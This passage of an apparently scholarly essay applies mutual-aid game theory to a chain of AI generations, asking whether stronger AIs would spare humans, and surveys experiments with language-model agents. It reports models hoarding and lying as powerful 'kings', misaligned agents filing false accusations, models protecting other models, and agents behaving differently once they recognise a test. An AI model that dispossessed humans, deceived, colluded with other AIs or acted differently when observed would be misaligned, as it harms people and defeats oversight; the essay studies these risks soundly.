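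Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 5 to the sick worker. Over ten periods, a worker can expect to contribute nine times and fall sick once, receiving 45 from the other nine, for a net gain of 36. A worker who refuses to contribute saves 1 but spends the next period in bad standing. If the scheme has a 90% chance of lasting another period, and the refuser has a 10% chance of falling sick in it, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 45 = 4.05. This is more than the 1 saved, so contributing is the better choice.

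Suppose that two of the ten can never contribute, although they fall sick as often as anyone else. Under a revised rule that Sugden describes, they are always in good standing, so an able worker who refuses to help them loses standing. Refusing saves 1, but the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 35 = 3.15, because an able worker who falls sick has seven able colleagues. Self-interested workers will therefore help people who can never help them. In this example, the rule fails only if fewer than four of the ten can contribute.

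The workers could instead adopt a rule that covers only those able to contribute. It is just as stable. Over ten periods, the expected gains are:

| | No scheme | Help everyone | Help only those who can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight able workers | 0 | 26 | 28 |
| Each of the two vulnerable workers | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Each able worker gains 2 by leaving the vulnerable out, and each vulnerable worker loses 40.

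Such a scheme can work even if some members are less able to help than others. In a PhD thesis on a similar game, Marietta Leina found that cooperation can be an equilibrium, under certain conditions, even when helping takes more from some members than from others. The two vulnerable workers are an extreme case, because they can't help at all.

### Sharing with someone who can't refuse

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, traced the exclusion of the weak to an assumption he called the Contribution Requirement, under which only those who contribute to the benefits of cooperation have a claim to a share. He used his Provider-Recipient game to argue that a theory of mutual advantage can do without this assumption.

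*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) describes the version of the game in the 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. Each round, agents meet a new partner and chance assigns their roles. Nobody knows when the game will end. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to share. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, which leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider chooses to give. The same agent may be a provider in one round and inactive in another, just as most people are helpless at some times in their lives and productive at others.

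An agent is innocent if it has always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if it has ever offered one of them less. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

Suppose Ada is the provider and Ben is inactive. Ben couldn't stop Ada from keeping the whole good, but she would then be guilty. She would receive nothing whenever she was a recipient, and active recipients would destroy whatever she produced. By giving Ben half now, she avoids losing half a good in every later round, except those in which she again provides for someone inactive. If the game is likely enough to continue, sharing with Ben is in her interest.

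The punishment is easier to explain for providers than for recipients, because a provider who gives a guilty agent nothing keeps the whole good, while a recipient who rejects a generous offer gives something up. In a chain of AI generations, an overtaken generation would be like Ben, unable to destroy what its successor took.

Agents who are often inactive do better if everyone shares with inactive recipients than if providers share only with active ones. Vanderschraaf calculated that in an unfavourable case, where every recipient an agent provides for is inactive, the agent must be inactive more than 29.29% of the time for this to hold.

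A simplified version of the game shows why this threshold exists. Suppose the agent is a provider in half of its active rounds and an active recipient in the other half. If everyone shares with everyone, the agent gets half a good in every round. If providers share only with active recipients, the agent keeps a whole good when it is the provider, gets half as an active recipient, and gets nothing when inactive. That averages 0.75 goods per active round. Universal sharing is better for the agent if it is inactive more than a third of the time, which is close to Vanderschraaf's figure for the full game.

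An AI generation might easily meet this condition. It could be the strongest for a few years and then depend on stronger generations for thousands of years, so it would want a rule that protected generations after they had been overtaken. But the threshold concerns how often the sharing agent is itself inactive. It doesn't show that this agent gains by sharing with others who are always inactive.

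### Could, must and would

Eriksson's objection starts from that gap. Able agents may do better by sharing with every inactive recipient than with none, but they do better still by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive. People with temporary illnesses would keep their protection, and so would most children. If nobody could tell who was permanently vulnerable, agents would have to choose between sharing with all inactive people and sharing with none. Eriksson points out that telling them apart is usually easy. It would be easier still for AIs to tell humans from other AIs.

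The threat of punishment doesn't answer this objection, because the right punishments can make self-interested agents do almost anything. Eriksson asks why such agents would set up a system that punished them for neglecting people they would all gain by excluding. In the mutual aid game, punishment is profitable once the inclusive rule exists, since everyone who refuses to help an offender saves 1. Self-interest can therefore sustain the inclusive rule, but it gives able workers no reason to introduce it.

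Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three complaints that critics often treat as one. The first is that a system of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, and Vanderschraaf's game is enough to refute it. The second is that protection would depend on circumstances. Van Schoelandt accepts this, and thinks that defenders of the theory must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. The third is that protection is unlikely, and Van Schoelandt treats this as an open question about which conditions favour protection.

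Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, grants that the game produces concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but the Vulnerability Objection requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. He therefore insists on a guarantee that the vulnerable are included, and does not accept an equilibrium that merely could include them. This dispute matters less for predicting what AIs will do than for developing a theory of justice. For prediction, Eriksson's doubt about what self-interested agents would choose is more serious.

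Some philosophers reply that everyone contributes something. Eriksson considers several proposals and finds that none covers everybody:

- Disabled people might add to the general level of trust in a society. But other people can be trusting too, and the benefit may be smaller than what the disabled person needs.
- They might give love to those who provide for them. But then someone's survival would depend on making a provider feel loved, and the provider could abuse them freely.
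- They might contribute by obeying the law. But this is worth only as much as the damage they could do by breaking it. Someone who can do no damage has nothing to offer in return for resources.

All three would also give humans only weak protection among much stronger AIs. Eriksson adds that contributing something is not enough, because the others care whether a person adds more than they take out.

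### How a rule can outgrow its purpose

Sugden agrees with Eriksson that able and vulnerable workers don't gain from each other. Two farmers who need help with their harvests would soon come to an understanding, but a worker who can give aid would have no reason of that kind to make a deal with one who never can. He still thinks the inclusive rule could arise, because people don't choose rules by calculation alone.

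The workers could come to accept a wider rule through habit. Hume observed that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose", and workers who already believe that everyone who is not sick should contribute need only a small mental step to add *if they can*. They could also widen the rule out of humanity, since their scheme gives each of them vital insurance and it would be inhumane to exclude colleagues who can't contribute through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule exists, following it is in everyone's interest.

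People then come to see the rule as a moral obligation. In Sugden's account, someone who expects others to follow a rule feels resentment when a person deliberately breaks it and causes harm, and bystanders who follow the rule sympathise. He thinks it matters little whether the obligation counts as justice or humanity. In Hume's time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local property taxes, so a duty of humanity could be as enforceable as a debt.

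Eriksson also thinks evolution might explain why people share so widely. Our ancestors gained from sharing overall, and working out exactly who would never share in return may have taken more attention than it was worth.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to machines. An AI that worked out the best action in each case, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would not extend a rule out of habit. It could identify humans as a separate group with almost no attention. Without sympathy, it would not act out of humanity either. But AIs that had learned a broad rule from people might keep applying it, and other AIs would then have a selfish reason to comply.

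By Sugden's test of mutual advantage, no two neighbouring generations in a chain would make a deal based on mutual aid, because the stronger one would give aid and get nothing back. In this respect, an overtaken AI generation is no better a partner than humans are.

### Two norms for a chain

The two rules for sick pay have counterparts among AI generations. A broad norm would be to spare every predecessor, including humans, while a narrow norm would be to spare every AI predecessor. The following comparison is an illustration, not a published result.

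Suppose that being spared is worth 10, and that sparing an AI predecessor takes 1 from its successor. Humans need protection from each AI generation in turn, and this also takes 1 each time. For simplicity, an AI generation needs protection only from its immediate successor, and nobody discounts the future. If everyone follows the norm, the totals are:

| Generation | Broad norm | Narrow norm |
|---|---|---|
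| Humans | 10 | 0 |
| First AI | 9 | 10 |
| Second AI | 8 | 9 |
| Third AI | 8 | 9 |

Every AI generation does better by 1 under the narrow norm, and humans lose everything.

Both norms can be stable. Under the narrow norm, the earlier condition applies without the discount, so a generation does better by sparing its AI predecessor if its chance of meeting a successor that follows the norm is above 10%. Under the broad norm, the second AI generation has to spare both humans and the first AI generation. Taking from either would lose it its standing, so its best alternative is to take from both and gain 2, which raises the threshold to 20%. Between 10% and 20%, only the narrow norm is stable. But if sparing humans means giving up only 0.01, the threshold for the broad norm falls to 10.1%, and the two norms are almost equally stable.

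Under the narrow norm, a generation that cared about humans could still spare them without losing its standing, but it would get no reward for doing so.

For AIs, the main danger of the narrow norm is that it might narrow further and exclude them too. Suppose an AI generation thinks that excluding humans would make its own successor more likely to exclude it. It would lose 10 if excluded, so an increase of more than ten percentage points in that risk would outweigh the 1 it gains by excluding humans. If it gains only 0.01 by excluding humans, an increase of more than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

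### Would the exclusions stop at humans?

In the earlier example of ten equally powerful groups, the fear of being next that Hanson describes deterred an attack if the chance of a second one was above about one in nine. Now suppose the victims are humans, the other nine groups are AIs, and the humans own only a tenth as much as each AI group. Each attacker gains so little that a 1.1% chance of a second attack is enough to deter it. However, the AIs might be almost certain that no second attack would follow.

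Everyone can easily tell which side of the boundary between humans and AIs they are on. Vanderschraaf expects human communities to limit membership in their systems of justice to humans, because that boundary stands out. AIs could use the same boundary to keep humans out. People kill billions of animals every year without fearing that their neighbours will attack them next. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no break between AI generations as obvious as the one between AIs and humans.

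But people who kill animals don't expect a stronger species to judge them by the same rule. An AI generation with a successor has more reason to worry about how others will describe what it did. It might say that it took from beings of a different kind, while its successor might decide that it took from beings too weak to resist. By then, the older generation would also be too weak to resist.

A norm that protected AIs but not humans might not protect every AI. An AI trained largely on human writing could have more in common with humans than with a much later machine, and emulations of human brains would be hard to place in either group. AIs unsure where they would fall would have more reason to support a broad norm that also covers humans.

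The narrow norm also puts the first AI generation in the position that humans would have under the broad one. It has no AI predecessor to spare, so it gives nothing up, but it expects the second generation to give up 1 to spare it. The second generation could therefore treat the first as the first had treated humans, by adopting a norm that protected only AIs from the second generation onward. The third could then exclude the second in the same way.

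Each generation would have to be confident of its own safety before it moved the line. Suppose it is sure to be safe if it spares everyone the current norm protects. If it moves the line to exclude its predecessor, it gains 1 whatever happens next, but loses 10 if its successor rejects the change or moves the line again to exclude it. Moving the line is worthwhile only if the chance of ending up safe is above 90%.

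A first AI generation that started under the broad norm would have to pass the same test before it excluded humans. It might well be 90% sure that its successor would accept an exclusion based on such an obvious difference. The second generation would probably be less sure that it could exclude the first and remain safe itself. The exclusions could therefore stop at humans, and the fear of being next would protect AIs from each other but would not protect humans. Humans would be safer if they needed very little. If they needed only 0.01, the first generation would have to be 99.9% sure before it risked excluding them.

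The broad norm also needs a boundary. Vanderschraaf concluded that, without a Contribution Requirement, a society might have to extend justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and he thought the theory's real problem was that it might include too much. A norm that protected every weaker creature would require more of each AI generation and might be harder to sustain. Humans might not be in good standing under such a norm, since they have killed so many animals and taken their land.

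### When observers judge the whole group

A generation may consist of several groups of AIs, some of which spare humans while others don't. If the successor gives the whole generation a single reputation, one group's restraint may not affect how the successor treats that group.

Suppose there are ten such groups, each of which would give up 1 by sparing humans and keep 10 if the successor spared the generation. If the successor condemns everyone as soon as one group takes from humans, a group gains from sparing them only if the other nine do too. If each of the nine has an 80% chance of sparing humans, independently of the others, the chance that all nine will is about 13%, and sparing them is just worthwhile. At 75%, the chance falls below 8%, and each group does better by taking from humans.

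A more lenient successor might condemn the generation only if most of its groups took from humans. If all ten groups were expected to spare humans, any one of them could then take without consequences. A strict collective verdict has one advantage for humans. Each group stands to lose 10 if any other group attacks humans, so the groups would have a strong reason to stop each other, provided the norm covered humans.

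Group judgments can also make exclusion spread. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) models a large population divided into two groups, where everyone follows the same leading-eight norm. Tolerant members ignore which group others belong to. Intolerant members give everyone in the other group a bad reputation and refuse to help them. They also assign a bad reputation to anyone who helps that group and a good one to anyone who refuses. This is harsher than the narrow norm, because an AI that spared humans would lose its good reputation among intolerant AIs.

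In the model, inequality means that members of the poorer group more often lack the resources to help when they intend to. Observers usually judge this failure as they would a refusal. In most cases, tolerant populations that could resist intolerance when the groups were equal became vulnerable to it as inequality grew. Once one group had turned intolerant, the other almost always became vulnerable too, especially if the intolerant group was the majority.

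The poor can even lose the support of other poor people. In one case, a tolerant minority made up 30% of the population and was much poorer than the intolerant majority. Under some norms, its members intended to help the majority about three times as often as they intended to help each other, because so many of the minority had bad reputations from being unable to help.

Sugden's revised rule avoids this mistake by letting people who can't contribute keep their good standing. AIs that judged humans only by what humans did for others might come to regard them as offenders, even if humans had never refused anything they were able to give.

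Two of the leading eight norms, neither of them Simple Standing or Stern Judging, resisted intolerance under all conditions. Under both, an agent with a bad reputation can recover only by helping an agent with a good one.

The model gives only limited support to the fear of being excluded next. Its two groups are fixed, so it can't show whether an intolerant group would later divide and turn on some of its own members. The first few intolerant individuals did cooperate less with their own group, because they punished members who helped outsiders. But once intolerant individuals had taken over the group, they cooperated with each other more than the tolerant members they replaced had. AIs could likewise exclude humans and get along better among themselves. Also, a group in the model that excludes the other gives up help it could have received, while AIs would give up no such help by excluding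 permanently vulnerable humans.

Martinez-Vaquero found that redistributing wealth could prevent intolerance if it reduced inequality and came early enough. In some conditions, it could also restore tolerance after one group had become intolerant. Once both groups were intolerant, no change in their wealth or inequality could restore tolerance.

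## What experiments with AI agents show

Game theory predicts what self-interested agents would do if they chose optimally. Language models, which underlie today's AI agents, may behave differently because developers first train them on human writing, which is full of ideas about fairness and punishment. Researchers have therefore had models play the donation game and similar games with each other.

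*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early test in which 12 agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give up any part of its holdings, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so no agent could repay a favour directly. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and all the agents in a run used the same model.

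Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its holdings on average. In the other two, it gave 44% and 47%, so a small difference at the start may have determined the outcome. GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. One of its first-generation agents planned to open by giving 20%, and one in the tenth generation planned to give 6%. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose and then collapsed.

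Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did better with this option, although they used it in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. Gemini agents used it in one encounter in seven and ended up with far fewer units.

The experiment tested whether cooperation spreads through advice, and the result depended heavily on the model. Developers have since replaced all three models. The "generations" also differed from those in a chain of successors, because survivors and newcomers played together as equals.

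### Newer models, contracts and mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Without any further arrangement, the newer models nearly always acted selfishly. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation pay, and measured how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved:

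| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The prisoner's dilemma shows how contracts and mediation work. In this version, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points. The defector then has 1 and the cooperator has 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

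A mediator plays for anyone who hands over the decision. If it cooperates when both players hand over their decisions and defects when only one does, a player who stays out can get a payoff of at most 1. In the experiment, the agents themselves proposed contracts and mediators and voted on them.

In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in these games too, if play is likely enough to continue and records go back through earlier partners. The agents cooperated far less than that. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as a reputation norm requires. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Partners lack a record only in the first round, when agents may be more hopeful, but the agents evidently put little trust in a good record. With reputation, they even cooperated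 more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what a calculating agent would do.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a society in which users keep switching to whichever model earns the most. With repeated games, mediation or contracts, the agents then achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. They did not do this calculation for reputation, so it is unclear whether competition between models would strengthen it in the same way.

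Mediation also did well in a simulated market. In Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents produced one good at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for every unit they consumed of two other goods. According to the summary in Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin's *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), among 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

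Neither contracts nor mediators would transfer easily to a chain of AI generations. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma works by threatening to defect against anyone who doesn't use it, but an overtaken generation has nothing to withhold from its successor. A contract works only if someone can make the stronger side honor it. Both could therefore help rival groups within one AI generation more than the generation before it.

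### Habit and incentive

A model might cooperate because it has learned to from human text, or because it works out that cooperating benefits it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) similarly distinguishes stakes that experimenters write into a prompt from stakes that a model imitates because of its training. It argues that experiments which give agents an explicit goal can't reveal what the models would have cared about without it.

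One way to separate habit from incentive is to remove the incentive and see who still helps. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, did this with eight models in a donation game where no pair met twice. In one condition, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In another, the recipient also sent everyone a message praising or criticising the donor. The shares of donors who helped, in a game without a fixed end, were:

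| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| *Chat models* | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Without gossip, a selfish agent gains nothing by helping, and none of the reasoning models helped. With gossip, an agent can gain by helping, and most of the reasoning models helped most of the time. When Zhu and colleagues gave the game a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. Some chat models kept helping at high rates, although they no longer gained by it.

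The last generation in a chain would take everything if it behaved like the reasoning models, but if it behaved like the chat models, it might spare its predecessor, even one that had dispossessed others.

Gossip worked much better here than reputation did in CoopEval. The results are hard to compare because the games and models differed, but part of the reason may be that the gossip messages included guidance on how to judge an act as well as a report of what had happened. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation fell sharply.

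Two attackers always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else, but with most models the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and learned whom to distrust. An AI generation would have less opportunity to do this, because it judges its predecessor only once.

These experiments had five runs per condition, and results for some models varied widely between runs. The agents also started with the habits their developers had given them, and developers may later train models to outcompete other agents.

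Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score, and rewarded each agent only for its own points. At the start of training, all the models earned more than purely greedy players would in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Training made them play greedily in all three games.

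In one of these games, two agents divide coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the agent with the winning hand. Both earn the most over time if they report their hands truthfully and give the coins to whoever values them more. The trained agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed every coin. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent against a fixed copy of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The trained agent sometimes argued that it deserved the coins because scissors beat rock, and the larger model gave way.

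Piche and colleagues then changed the training rule to favour actions that also helped an agent's partner when the agent had recently been doing well, and to discourage those actions when it had been doing badly. Most agents trained this way learned to cooperate and to punish greed. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, compared with 1 point without the new rule.

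In the coin game, the new agents earned about 42 points a round each when paired with each other. When paired with agents that had learned to maximise the joint total and didn't retaliate, they earned about 45 and their partners earned about 37. Results varied considerably between runs, but the trained agents also took more from unconditional cooperators in the third game. Agents that cooperate because their partner can punish them may take more from a partner who can't. In a chain, humans would be unable to punish, and only punishment by a later generation could make up for that.

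The new method also failed in two of eight runs, which ended in greedy play. Training broke down when Piche and colleagues tried the method on a model from another family. All the games had only two players, so no player could punish on behalf of another.

These results suggest that ordinary competitive training can remove cooperative habits learned from human text. Habits that survive would not necessarily support a norm of sparing weaker predecessors either, because researchers found in 2026 that models sometimes protected other models, including uncooperative ones.

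### When one agent has power over the others

In all the experiments so far, the players had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closest to testing the strong against the weak, and it adapts an experiment with human participants. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round they take money out, whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar anyone leaves in.

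In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the others, three weaker agents choose first and a stronger one chooses after seeing what they took. A "boss" can also take up to $30, while a "king" can take everything left. In the last version, the king also tells the others how much the pool holds, and can lie. Borah ran each version five times per model, with the same model in every role. For six of the 11 models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in these shares of the runs:

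| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, the average survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The more of the remaining money the strongest agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

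The greedy kings usually harmed themselves too. Suppose the three weaker agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 points but destroys the pool. Taking only $15 earns the king 20 points, 5 for the money it takes and 15 for the $60 it leaves. The pool then refills, so the king can earn 20 points again in the next round. Restraint therefore earns far more over 12 rounds, but GPT-4o mini as king took 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round.

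In a separate test, Borah checked whether six of the models understood this by asking them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. They chose the sustainable plan 92% to 96% of the time, but most didn't follow such a plan when they had the power to take everything.

This result weakens arguments that rely on an AI's long-term interest. The reward for restraint came in the next round, with no doubt about whether a successor would arrive or what it would think. In a chain of AI generations, the reward would come later and be much less certain. Stronger models might plan better, but in this experiment better planning could have protected the weak only until the last round, because agents knew how many rounds remained. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little at first and a large share in the last round.

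Not every model abused its position. Gemini 3.1 Flash, like GPT-4o, kept the pool from collapsing in every run as an honest king. The experiment also left out the pressures that are supposed to restrain stronger agents in a chain. The weaker agents couldn't complain to anyone, no outsider judged the king, and no stronger king was coming. The experiment therefore shows how some models behave with power and no reputation to protect, but not whether a reputation would restrain them.

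### How models judge a refusal to help

A norm of sparing weaker predecessors also needs judges who can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. They told the model whether it had previously considered the recipient good or bad, and asked it to rate the person who had helped or refused.

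Twenty of the 21 models generally agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing is bad. When the recipient was bad, most still approved of helping but disagreed with each other about refusing. Their judgments fell between image scoring, under which every refusal is bad, and Simple Standing, under which refusing to help a bad person is acceptable. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, under which helping a bad person is bad.

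In a chain of AI generations, judges like the older models would often condemn a generation for punishing an offender, while judges like the newer models would make that mistake less often.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who followed such norms. Each act of help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared the same opinions of one another, people cooperated about 96% of the time under norms close to Stern Judging, 75% near Simple Standing and 51% near image scoring. When people formed their opinions separately, cooperation under Llama 3.3's norm fell almost to zero. Cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, was only moderate but fell much less.

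Instructions changed the models' judgements, though not always usefully. When Pires and colleagues told models to judge in whatever way would maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which would weaken the threat of punishment in a chain of AI generations.

Nearly all the models also judged the same behaviour somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names. If names can affect a judgement, whether the victim is a human or an AI might too. The descriptions were all about people, so the results can't show whether models would judge the dispossession of humans as harshly as the dispossession of an AI. The models also had nothing to gain from their judgements, whereas a successor in a chain could keep what it took from a predecessor it found guilty.

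### Accusers who profit from a conviction

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that do gain from accusing others. The agents competed to market products on social media, run a popular chatbot service or catch fish from a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the accused. Half of the agents in each population used a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims. Some of these models had learned bad behaviour from insecure computer code and bad advice, without any training on reporting.

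In the marketing and chatbot contests, these misaligned agents filed many false reports against rivals, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate because telling the truth served their interests. Removing an agent that was overfishing left more fish for everyone else.

Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. Having a small language model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of contest and misaligned agent, but false accusers could try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well in some cases and worse than chance in one, partly because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

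The most reliable remedy gave each accuser a reputation, with penalties that grow each time. If v is the number of reports that passed the check and f the number that failed, the reputation is

(2 + v) / [3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)],

where k sets how severe the penalties are. An agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. It would then need 18 accurate reports to get back to 2/3. Reports from agents with poor reputations count for less, and several may be necessary to trigger a check. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

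A chain couldn't use this remedy directly, because the remedy relies on agents filing many reports and a generation may accuse only one predecessor in its lifetime. Rival groups that regularly accused each other could build up enough reports, but they would still need someone able to check the reports and remove offenders.

Punishment may also fail to change an offender's behaviour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town of ten agents, all using a Grok model, in which agents could steal from, threaten or attack each other. One agent was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed most of the crimes. In one study it received 54 of the 57 punishments. After half of all punishments, the punished agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour. Offenders also attacked agents who had reported them.

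Enforcement may have deterred agents other than the main offender. These agents committed 39 crimes in five runs without enforcement, 18 when victims and witnesses could report crimes, and nine when a signed record could also prove every report. But total crime rose from 191 to 267 with reporting alone and to 260 with the signed record, because the main offender became more active. These figures are only suggestive, since there were few runs and the results varied widely between them. They fit a broader pattern in which incentives influence models that pursue the reward at stake, but not an agent whose instructions favour conflict.

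In another study, three organisations shared the town, and one of them ran the system that decided which acts to allow and which accusations to uphold. When that organisation cheated, the system allowed 71 crimes by the organisation's agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of their false reports against others. The victims never proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have.

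When every organisation instead checked a shared, signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. This supports the idea that rival groups should each keep a copy of the record. However, the agents could not attack the record system, and two of the researchers had designed its protocol. The organisations were also about equally strong, and a much stronger generation might ignore everyone else's copy.

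### Testing a chain directly

None of the studies reported here tested a chain in which each agent can harm or spare its predecessor and then faces a successor that can do the same to it. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run.

The first player would represent humans, hold 10 points and never make a decision. Each later player would also hold 10 points and could gain 1 more by wiping out its predecessor's 10. After each decision, the chain would have a 90% chance of continuing. If it continued, the next player would see the record and face the same choice. A player that spared its predecessor would give up 1 point, as in the earlier examples, in the hope of keeping its own 10.

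The most important quantity to measure is d, how much a good record raises the chance that a successor will spare a player. Experimenters could measure it by asking each agent what it would do after every possible history, as Offerman and colleagues did with people. A selfish agent does better by sparing if 0.9 × d × 10 is greater than 1, which requires d to be above about 0.11. Suppose agents would spare 95% of predecessors with a good record and 90% of those with a bad one. Nearly everyone would survive, but d would be only 0.05. Selfish agents would then do better by taking, so the norm's apparent success would depend entirely on habit.

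Changing one condition at a time would then test the main parts of the argument:

- **Hidden records.** If successors can't see what a player did, any sparing that remains must come from habit.
- **A known last player.** If that player still spares its predecessor, this can't be because it fears a successor.
- **Short memories.** With records that cover only the last two decisions, theory predicts that selfish agents will stop sparing. Models that don't reason that far ahead might continue.
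- **Human and AI predecessors.** Each player could decide separately about the first player and the most recent AI. If agents spare only the AI, and successors don't hold this against them, they have adopted the narrow norm.
- **Disputed evidence.** Players could write the only account of what they did, so that experimenters could see how often they lie and whether successors believe them.

The order of play would give each successor power over its predecessor, but it wouldn't make the successor more capable. To test the effect of capability as well, experimenters could use an older model for the first AI player and newer ones for those that follow. The newer models might be better at detecting false accounts, or less likely to treat an older model as part of their group. Experimenters would need to try several model families, since a single developer's newer models may behave differently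 for reasons other than capability.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether agents have developed a norm that could be applied here. The agents should settle on similar behaviour, that behaviour should disappear when they can no longer reward or punish each other, and separate groups in similar conditions should sometimes settle on different rules. If some groups learned to spare everyone, others to spare only AIs, and others to take, that would support the theoretical claim that a chain has several possible equilibria.

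A second stage would train the agents over thousands of chains, rewarding them only for their own points. Piche and colleagues' results from two-player games suggest that this could gradually remove inherited kindness. In those games, though, nobody outside the pair could punish a player for taking, as a successor could in a chain. If agents trained with visible records still spared their predecessors, but agents trained with hidden records did not, reputation would be the likely reason.

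The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Researchers would need roughly 350 independent decisions in each condition to reliably distinguish a sparing rate of 60% from one of 70%, and decisions within the same chain are not independent. Agents would also be playing for points rather than for their survival. A model that recognised the test might spare its predecessor because the experimenters seemed to want that, and behave differently when it had real power over someone.

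## What this means for humans as the weakest link

Humans would be the first to depend on a sparing norm, before anyone knew whether it worked. They also have no predecessor in the chain, so they can't point to a generation they spared. Under standing rules this doesn't count against them, but an AI that wanted positive evidence of human restraint would have to look at other behavior, such as how people treat animals and older AI models.

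Humans are easy to tell apart from every AI generation, and once overtaken they can't punish any generation that harms them. They also need every new generation to spare them. If each one independently has a 95% chance of doing so, humans have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

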